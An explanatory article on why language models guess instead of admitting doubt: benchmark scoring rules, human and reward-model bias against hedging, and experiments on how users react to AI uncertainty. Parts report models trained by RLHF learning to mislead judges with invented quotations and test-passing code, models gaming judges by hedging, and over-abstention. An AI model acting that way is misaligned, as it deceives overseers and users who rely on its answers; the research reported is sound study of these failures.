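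In the other three columns the check raised every score, and all of the increases were statistically significant. The rubric doesn't have to be open for this to happen. In the second column, a penalty of 1 that the models weren't told about still made the check worthwhile.

Opening the rubric also made the models score better at L = 1 even without the check. Telling Grok 4 the rule raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check did under the closed rubric. Some of its wrong answers under the closed rubric were therefore avoidable with an instruction alone.

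The check also no longer hurts at L = 0, but this result is weaker than it sounds. Abstaining makes no sense when the instructions are to guess, so the researchers replaced the check with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gain was only 1 or 2 points per 100 questions, and the model had to do roughly three times as much work, which the researchers didn't adjust for. They also ran every model on its default settings, so the rows aren't a reliable ranking of the four companies.

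The check also reduces the number of correct answers. Per 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 10 fewer correct answers and about 19 fewer wrong ones, so the check is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a correct one. GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones, so the check is worthwhile if the penalty is more than roughly 0.23 times that credit.

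At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though they abstained more as the penalty rose. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, although the instructions implied that it should answer only if it was more than 75% sure. The models were badly overconfident even when told the penalty. The check raised their scores here too, probably because comparing two answers reveals some doubt that a single answer doesn't.

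### Users rarely state a threshold

People who ask a chatbot for someone's birthday don't tell it to answer only if it's 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real use in that respect. A model could learn to abstain perfectly whenever a prompt mentions a penalty but keep guessing in ordinary conversations. Its open-rubric scores would then improve without any difference that users would notice.

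They also mention the alternative of keeping the rubric closed and choosing penalties to suit each question. That would test whether a model can tell for itself that getting an elevator's capacity right matters more than getting an acronym right. But someone would have to put a number on each harm, which they say is hard.

The objection is a good reason not to use open-rubric scores to measure how often a model hallucinates in normal use, but it weakens the argument about incentives less. An open rubric at L = 0 doesn't reward a model for being cautious by default, but it no longer penalizes one that is. GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, yet it still beat o4-mini on accuracy when prompted to guess. Under open rubrics, a developer could sell the cautious version without losing its place on an accuracy leaderboard. A company that uses a model in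 its own product could also state a threshold once, in the standing instructions, so that users wouldn't have to.

### Who penalises errors now?

Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks) for the *net score*, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This is the rule with L = 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. They consider a 50% threshold wrong for some uses but arguably better than the usual threshold of zero.

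Artificial Analysis applies the same formula to many more models. Its test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means a model gives as many wrong answers as correct ones.

Artificial Analysis criticizes accuracy scores in its launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), much as Kalai and colleagues do, but only for questions of fact. In other work, such as coding a new feature, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. That fits the threshold rule, because someone who can run the code and see it fail loses little from a bad attempt, so L is small.

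When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, which came first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A program that always abstained would so have come fourth. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26% or 28% (the article gives both).

### What an 86% hallucination rate means

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% cannot be the share of its answers that were false, because 57% of all its responses were correct.

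The rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly answered + not attempted)

GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, and 86% of 43% is 37%. So it gave a wrong answer to about 37% of all the questions. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, confirms this, because it gives GPT-5.5 a net score of 20, which is 57 minus 37. The same arithmetic recovers the approximate results of the two models that beat it on net score, starting from their hallucination rates and net scores:

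| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first on accuracy but third on net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Its position below Gemini is fairly secure, because it gave about 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions and only about 2 more correct ones. It would rank above Claude Opus 4.7 if the penalty for an error were less than about two thirds of a point.

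The denominator also makes it hard to compare hallucination rates over time. VentureBeat gave a rate of 51% for GPT-5.1, so the rate seems to have risen by 35 points by GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.1's net score at launch was between 0 and 4.8, which means, if both figures come from the same version of the model, that it got roughly 35% of the questions right and 33% wrong. GPT-5.5 got about 22 points more right and only about 4 points more wrong. Abstentions and partial answers together fell from about a third of the questions to 6%, and most of that drop was in abstentions. Whether this was an improvement again depends on how much harm an error does, but it was not the collapse in reliability that a reader might infer from the two rates.

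### The latest scores and their weight

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, so the scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

On the results page for the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the most accurate model again does not have the best net score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answers about 59% correctly and only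 about 5% wrongly.

Kalai and colleagues want the main scoreboards to change, because they think a few separate tests have little effect against hundreds that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly done this by making AA-Omniscience 15% of its Intelligence Index, the overall score it uses to compare models. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%, rather than using the test's net score. In version 4 of the index, according to VentureBeat, the two were weighted equally, at 6.25% each.

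Even a 5% weight can change which model scores higher. On these weights, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 10.3 of the 15 available points and Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 8.4. If all 15 points had been for accuracy, Claude Fable 5.1 would have led by about 10.2 to 8.8.

But the formula sometimes gives a model a lower score for knowing more. Under the present weights, GPT-5.5's April results would earn 5.7 points for accuracy and 0.7 for avoiding hallucination, or 6.4 in total. If it then learned the answers to the 6% of questions it had answered only partially or not at all, its accuracy would rise to 63%. But errors would then be the only responses left in the denominator of its hallucination rate, so that rate would be 100% and its total would fall to 6.3. The net score doesn't have this defect, and would rise from 20 to 26 in the same example.

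The remaining 85% of the index mostly measures completed tasks and correct answers. One part is HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Models are prompted to state their confidence in each answer, but Artificial Analysis scores only whether the answer is right. A calibration score wouldn't make up for this, because calibration error doesn't measure hallucination.

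Outside the index, Artificial Analysis also runs tests that withhold credit for work containing false statements. In Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, a document that meets every other requirement gets zero if it contains a material hallucination. In another test, which uses long medical records, an answer passes only if it is complete and makes no claim that contradicts the record. These rules remove the reward for convincing but false answers, but they don't make abstaining score any better than failing, because an unfinished document or incomplete answer also earns nothing.

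### When silence scores too well

Any rule that rewards abstention can also reward a model for abstaining too much. The hallucination rate is especially vulnerable to this. A program that never answered would have a rate of 0% and get all 5 points that the Intelligence Index gives for avoiding hallucination, while GPT-5.5 gets 0.7. The program would get no points for accuracy, which is a good reason to count both.

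Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis results page, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score. It therefore got no more than about 48% of the questions right and no more than 4% wrong, leaving roughly half without a complete answer. The published scores don't show whether it was too cautious or didn't know the answers.

An open rubric can show whether a model's abstentions are justified. If a model abstains on half the questions and then gets few of them right when the prompt tells it to guess, its caution was justified, as GPT-5-mini's mostly was. If it gets most of them right, it was withholding useful answers. This is a strong argument for testing models at several penalties, including zero, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Training can also make a model abstain too much. In *KARL*, the model that received a fixed reward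 for abstaining kept abstaining until it stopped learning.

Like binary grading, these rules give no credit for a hedge. Artificial Analysis's grader labels each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and no label records how sure the response sounded. If a model is 60% sure that PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, and a wrong answer loses 1 point, its expected score is 0.2 whether it states the answer flatly or adds that it isn't certain.

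## Do people comparing two answers prefer the confident one?

Benchmarks mostly don't measure tone, so they can't explain why chatbots sound sure when they guess. Human ratings might explain it, because developers use them to train models. In the most direct test, participants chose a confident falsehood over an admission of ignorance about 70% of the time, even though the researchers had told them it was false. The experiment is too flawed to support a precise figure. There is better evidence that raters overlook errors in assertive text, and that the automated judges developers use in training give hedged answers lower scores even when they are right.

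### A falsehood or an admission of ignorance

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) ran four experiments with American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks. Each participant chose between two ChatGPT responses five times and received 50 cents for about three minutes' work.

Experiment C asked about recent events that ChatGPT couldn't know about. The instructions told participants that ChatGPT admitted in one response that it might not know and gave false information in the other, so anyone who read the instructions could tell which response was false. Participants still chose the false one 247 times out of 355.

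Experiment D added a quiz. After a participant chose a response, the other one disappeared, and the participant had to judge whether a sentence in the chosen response was true or false. Participants who judged wrongly had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. This gave people a small reason to care about accuracy, but it hardly changed their choices.

Experiments A and B compared two versions of the same text. In one version, true statements were bold and underlined, and false ones were grey and crossed out. The other had no markings.

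| Experiment | Options | Quiz? | Participants | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Unmarked or marked text | No | 74 | 60% of 370 choices for unmarked |
| B | Unmarked or marked text | Yes | 75 | 51% of 375 choices for unmarked |
| C | Falsehood or admission | No | 71 | 69.6% of 355 choices for the falsehood |
| D | Falsehood or admission | Yes | 80 | 68.25% of 400 choices for the falsehood |

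Experiments A and B provide little evidence about confidence, because the wording was the same in both versions. Participants could see the versions side by side, learn from the marked one which statements were false, and then pick whichever was easier to read. Several commented that the unmarked text looked neater and that the marked text was more convenient for checking facts. When the quiz made the markings useful, the preference for unmarked text almost disappeared.

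Experiments C and D are more relevant, because they test whether people will choose an answer after learning that it is false. But the participants hadn't asked the questions and had no use for the answers. When asked which response they "prefer", they might choose the one that is more interesting to read, or the one that looks more like what a chatbot is supposed to do, without wanting to be misinformed.

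### How far to trust the 70%

The statistical tests treat each choice as if it came from a different person. If people who chose the falsehood once tended to choose it every time, Experiment C had closer to 71 independent observations than 355. In the worst case, where each person made the same choice all five times, the test statistic would shrink to a fifth of its published value. The results of C and D would still be significant (p is about 0.001 for both), but the result of A would not (p is about 0.08). So this mistake doesn't explain the preference for falsehoods.

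Inattention is a bigger concern. In Experiment B, about a quarter of the people who chose the marked text got the quiz wrong, even though they could still see the markings, which revealed the answer. In Experiment D, 85% of those who chose the falsehood passed the quiz, but half would have passed by guessing. Men who chose the falsehood failed 35% of the time, compared with 10% for women.

If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, there was one lucky right answer for each wrong one. Removing both as a rough correction leaves about 191 choices for the falsehood and 107 for the admission, so the falsehood still got 64% of the choices.

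The paper also contains errors. Its table of results by gender shows 247 choices for the admission in Experiment C and 108 for the falsehood, the reverse of the text. The table's labels are probably swapped, since the abstract and the rest of the paper match the text. If the table were right, the main finding would be reversed. For Experiment D, the tables by gender and education add up to 405 and 404 choices instead of 400.

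The results by education in Experiment D are strange:

| Education | Choices | Chose the falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High school | 10 | 10% |
| Bachelor's degree | 350 | 76% |
| Graduate school | 44 | 16% |

It is hard to see why people with bachelor's degrees would prefer falsehoods when those with less or more education avoid them. At five choices each, the high-school group was only two people and the graduate group about nine, so a few people with consistent habits could have produced the pattern. Education made no significant difference in the other three experiments.

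Participants' opinions also conflict with their choices. In Experiment D, they gave an average score of 4.8 out of 5 to the statement that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information, and 1.25 to the statement that it should provide information even if it is incorrect. In Experiment C the scores were 4.11 and 3.17. Participants in both experiments commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted that it didn't know something.

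Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who approve of healthy food but eat junk food. That could be right for Experiment C, but it is less convincing for Experiment D, where a group that almost unanimously rejected incorrect information had chosen it two times out of three. Some of them may not have understood what they were choosing. Either way, a company that recorded only which responses people picked, and not their opinions, would conclude that they like falsehoods.

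The experiments are decent evidence that many people will pick a confident but false answer when nothing depends on their choice, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT's users would do so.

### From a choice to a habit

Companies use choices like these in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the part of post-training that uses a reward model to score answers. The developer adjusts the reward model until the differences between scores predict which answers raters chose, then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often.

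Under the usual formula, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If raters choose a firm answer over an admission of ignorance 70% of the time, the reward model should score the firm answer about 0.85 higher. If they have no preference, it should score the two equally. The reward model is trained only on which answer raters chose, with no information about which was true.

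Training can greatly exaggerate a mild preference. Developers usually include a penalty, of strength β, that keeps the chatbot from changing too much. In the idealised case, training multiplies the odds of the firm answer by e^(0.85/β). Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give a firm answer or admit ignorance. With β = 1, it ends up giving the firm answer 70% of the time, the same share that raters chose. With β = 0.2, it gives the firm answer almost 99% of the time, even though raters preferred the admission of ignorance 30% of the time.

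### Do raters dislike doubt?

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a preference for confident answers in four datasets of comparisons used to train a public reward model. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so a text with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time.

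That is a small disadvantage, and hedging may not account for all of it. Writers and models tend to hedge when they know less, so the hedged texts could have been worse in other ways. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, and plain statements did better than either hedged or emphatic ones.

An answer without a hedge can sound certain even if its wording isn't emphatic. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw trivia questions about little-known capital cities along with the beginning of an AI's answer, and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, and just as often when it was plain. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

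Other participants played 50 rounds with feedback after each one. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, players learned within about 20 rounds to rely on almost all of the firm answers and almost none of the hedged ones. Even after the AI's wording had become reliable, a group that had seen five confident errors early on made the right decision only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had instead seen five needlessly hedged correct answers. Raters who mark down hedges may therefore be removing a cue that users could have learned to use.

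The reward model trained on these comparisons gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Zhou and colleagues also compared models from before and after RLHF. When prompted to express their confidence, OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 models and Meta's base Llama 2 models produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the versions with RLHF did the opposite. This fits the theory that human feedback taught the models to sound sure, but the versions differ in more than the feedback, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

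### Errors that raters don't notice

Raters may also reward confidence because it makes errors harder to spot. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed several models to write either cautiously or assertively. They asked crowd workers to look for factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google, and checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. These are the shares of outputs with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

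| Instruction to the model | Found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers thought that the assertive outputs were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the reverse. With about 60 outputs per style in the researchers' sample, their ranking of the three is uncertain. The gap in the last row is too large to dismiss in the same way. (The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.)

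Assertive outputs also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which causes which, since good answers might sound more assertive.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a developer trains on such judgments. In the main task, a small Llama 2 model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two different reward models, one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena and one that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments. For a programming task, the reward was for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people checked code.

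People with relevant experience then judged the answers, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

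The models hardly became more accurate, but they became better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing a quotation full of statistics. One judge agreed with such an answer because of its figures. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the few tests that judges had time to write.

These judges approved wrong answers because they couldn't find the mistakes in time, not because they preferred falsehoods. Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct judgments, typically $3 instead of $1.50 on the reading task, and the judges spent at least as much effort on the trained models' answers as on the others. When the researchers instead trained a model on whether its answers were correct, it misled people far less often and its accuracy improved.

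The experiment doesn't cover hedging or abstaining, because the model always had to defend one of two options. But it suggests why a rating system might favour a persuasive guess even if every rater wants the truth. More time and better ways of checking would help raters like these, but not the participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, who already knew which response was false.

### Newer reward models still penalise hedges

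These studies used models from 2023 or earlier. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had examined (DeBERTa in the table below) and one that led a prominent reward-model leaderboard. They took correct and incorrect answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects, and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of them.

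A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged error, and a plain error last. The table shows how often each model got two of those comparisons right, as a simple average over four sets of questions. The last column shows how much less often a correct answer won when it was hedged.

| Reward model | Hedged error above plain error | Hedged correct answer above plain error | Cost of hedging a correct answer |
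| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 31 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 23 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27 points |

All five reward models were biased against hedged errors, since a model unaffected by tone would score about 50% in the first column. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, almost always scored the plain error higher. But on one set of questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged error higher 63% of the time.

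The second column is more worrying because a chatbot that is right but says it isn't sure would lose to a confident error about half the time or more. The four newer reward models judge answers much better than DeBERTa overall, yet they all penalize hedging a correct answer more than it does.

There may be a simple way to reduce the penalty reward models give hedged answers. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers before scoring it. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for hedged and plain answers, and took the difference between the averages as the direction in which hedging changes an answer's representation. They then removed that component from every answer's representation. The penalty for hedging a correct answer fell to less than 2 points for all five models, and DeBERTa began to score hedged answers slightly higher than plain ones. Accuracy on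 a general test of reward models hardly changed. The corrected models also tended to give hedged answers higher scores on questions they got wrong, and plain answers higher scores on questions they got right.

That makes the bias look more like an accident of training than a necessary part of judging quality. But Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the corrected models, so the fix might not change what users see. Commercial reward models are also private. Companies may have already corrected this bias, or their models may have a worse version of it.

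### When the judge is a language model

Developers also ask ordinary language models to grade answers, which is cheaper than hiring people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, was biased against phrases that express how sure an answer is. The bias was stronger against phrases expressing doubt than against those expressing certainty. Plain statements also did best in the human comparisons.

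Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to play the part of their participants, matching each person's gender, age and education. ChatGPT chose the admission of ignorance 71% of the time in Experiment C and 87% in Experiment D, whereas people chose it about 30% and 32% of the time. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT could check users' choices before OpenAI trains on them.

The two findings may be compatible. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, the instructions stated that one response was false. In ordinary use, a judge has to detect a false response without being told there is one, and if it can't, it may treat a hedge as a sign of a bad answer. If so, ChatGPT would be a much less useful check on real conversations than on these experiments.

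Automated judges can also reward hedging too much. A judge that looks for false claims might accept "possibly a dog" where it would have penalized "a dog". *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write image captions, in which a judge compares the individual claims in a caption. To stop models from gaming the judge by hedging everything, the method allows a certain number of words such as "possibly" and "seems", depending on the caption's length. Each one beyond that reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by 39%. Whether automated grading rewards sounding sure therefore depends on what the judge checks, and an overcorrected judge could produce a chatbot that hedges every sentence.

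### Votes against refusals

Public voters seem to penalize models heavily for not answering. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes found that a model's win rate fell from 36% to 8% when it refused on ethical grounds. Kireyev points out that the study made no causal adjustment. Requests that lead to refusals differ from other requests, and the people who make them may differ too.

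Kireyev tried to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Using public conversation logs, he compared how often users sent another message in each case. He had precise enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Refusals therefore put some people off, but less consistently than the votes suggest. Voters on Chatbot Arena also see another model's answer on the same screen, which makes a refusal look worse.

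None of this shows how people would vote on "I don't know". *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines refusals as declining a request to maintain safety and ethical standards. A user who gets a refusal can reasonably suspect that the model is withholding an answer, and the competing answer may be what the user wanted. When a model lacks the answer, as it might if asked what PGGB stands for, nothing is being withheld and the competing answer may be invented. Kireyev's data come from requests that a moderation system had scored as at least slightly risky, so few are likely to be about obscure acronyms.

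The way a chatbot refuses a request affects how people react, and the way it says it doesn't know something might too. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to responses that complied in part. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* summarises earlier research in which users preferred refusals that gave a reason or suggested an alternative. A chatbot that doesn't know an acronym could say what field the acronym probably comes from and where to look it up, but these studies didn't test answers like that.

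Ratings can also fail to distinguish a model that says it doesn't know from one that refuses on policy grounds. Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered a response's overall rating more than any other fault, including factual errors. When they told models to sound uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, refusals rose from 3.5% of responses to 24%. Given that instruction and asked how to make sloe gin, a Cohere model said it didn't know much about it and explained ordinary gin instead, while Llama 2 said it didn't want to encourage anything harmful or illegal. The crowd workers' form had a single box for refusals, so they couldn't record which reason a model gave.

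## How do people act when an AI says it is unsure?

Raters tend to mark hedged answers down, and people making decisions with an AI's help follow it less often when it plainly says "I'm not sure." In the best experiment on this, the hedge also made people's decisions more accurate, but it made them less keen to use the system. Other experiments didn't find the gain in accuracy. The gain seems to depend on whether users have a better source to check, how the doubt appears on the screen, and whether the AI hedges its wrong answers rather than its right ones.

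### Why less trust can be a gain

Researchers call following a wrong AI answer *overreliance* and rejecting a right one *underreliance*. Expressing uncertainty tends to reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so whether it helps people depends on how often the AI is wrong and what they do instead of following it.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured both effects. They gave 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Some participants worked without AI. The rest saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had taken almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four. Everyone could search the web. Here is how often people ended up with the correct answer when the AI never hedged, compared with people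 who had no AI:

| | Questions the AI got right | Questions the AI got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |

The AI raised users' accuracy by about 11 points when it was right and lowered it by about 32 points when it was wrong. If people followed a more accurate AI just as often, it would need to be right on about 75% of such questions for its users to do as well as people who looked things up themselves. This AI was right on 50%, so almost anything that made people trust it less would probably have helped them.

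### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Two more groups saw the same answers with a hedge on half of them. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and the other's were impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
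| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Desire to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

The first-person group differed significantly from the no-hedge group on all four measures, while the impersonal group did not differ significantly from it on any. People made the best decisions with the first-person version of the AI, even though it was the version they least wanted to use. They rated it before the researchers reminded them that some of its answers might have been wrong, and many probably didn't know how well they had done. A company that surveyed users at that point would have concluded that first-person hedges were a mistake.

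Impersonal hedges didn't make the system less appealing, but their 4-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The two kinds of hedge may have differed in appeal because people blamed different things for the doubt. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed doubt, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed the question or the available sources. A few participants were more cynical, including one who thought the system hedged to escape responsibility for its errors.

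The first-person group was more accurate even when the AI didn't hedge. They got 75.7% of questions right when it hedged and 73.6% when it didn't, and both figures are about 10 points higher than for people who never saw a hedge. Seeing an occasional "I'm not sure" may have made people warier of everything the system told them. These estimates have wide margins of error and come from separate statistical models, so the evidence is only suggestive.

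An AI that is right 95% of the time would probably make its users less accurate by hedging at random, and it can help them only if its hedges fall mainly on its errors. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. On those figures, random hedging helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 when it was wrong, which puts the threshold at about 43%. The breakdown was exploratory and the exact thresholds shouldn't be taken seriously, but the general point holds.

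### Doubting without a better source

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied whether readers can tell which answers to doubt. Across the main experiments, 301 people read an AI's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered academic multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the probability that each model assigned to its own answers, which users don't normally see.

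The study compared readers with models using *AUC* (area under the curve, also called *AUROC*), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the readers.

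In a second round, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and began each one with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, although long explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (their AUC was 0.54, compared with 0.57 when they saw only a sentence giving the answer and the model's confidence).

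Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers estimated the AI's accuracy better and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This selection simulates a chatbot that hedges when its confidence is low, though no participant used such a chatbot throughout the experiment.

Even so, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They gave the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. They had been told to use the AI's response and their own knowledge, and most knew little about the subjects. Kim's participants could search the web, and those who searched without AI got 74% of the answers right. A good hedge tells users which answers to check, but users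 who have no way to check can only guess for themselves.

The hedge can still be useful, because outside an experiment people can often put off a decision. Someone who learns that an answer about a drug dose is doubtful can wait and ask a pharmacist. The multiple-choice task required an answer to every question, so participants couldn't put off a decision.

### Shaded words, diagrams and bars

A chatbot can also show its doubt graphically and attach it to part of an answer. One might expect more detail to help people check the right things. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this on 192 people with university degrees, who answered eight medical questions much like Kim's, again with the AI right on half. Forty-eight people saw plain answers, and each of the other three groups of 48 saw one kind of mark:

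- Words: red shading behind each word, darker where the model had given that word a lower probability.
- Relations: a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage.
- Whole answer: a single bar showing how uncertain the model was overall.

| Marks | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
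| Words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Relations | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

Marking individual words to show the AI's uncertainty made people agree with it more, though a warning should make them agree less. Agreement rose by about 6 points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Perhaps readers who see a few words in red assume that the others have been checked. The shading also measures how predictable a word was, not whether the statement is true, and a word in a true statement can be hard to predict because a synonym would fit equally well.

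The relation-level and whole-answer marks left agreement roughly unchanged but made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also reduced outside checking: people clicked a link on 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports rates for this group of 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which can't average 31.8%. The diagram was meant to encourage scrutiny, but people seem to have used it as a substitute for checking. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information.

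No kind of mark made people significantly more accurate. Oddly, Kim's hedges, which were random, helped more than marks computed from the model's output. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates were too confident, in which case many of the marks would have reassured people about wrong answers. "I'm not sure" is also harder to overlook than a short red bar. The experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the design, because each level used a different way of calculating doubt and a different graphic. But a company that adds confidence marks to its chatbot shouldn't assume that they make users careful.

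### Does a chatbot's hedge deserve attention?

These experiments controlled the AI's hedges. In practice, users see the hedges a model produces unprompted, and those may not appear on its wrong answers.

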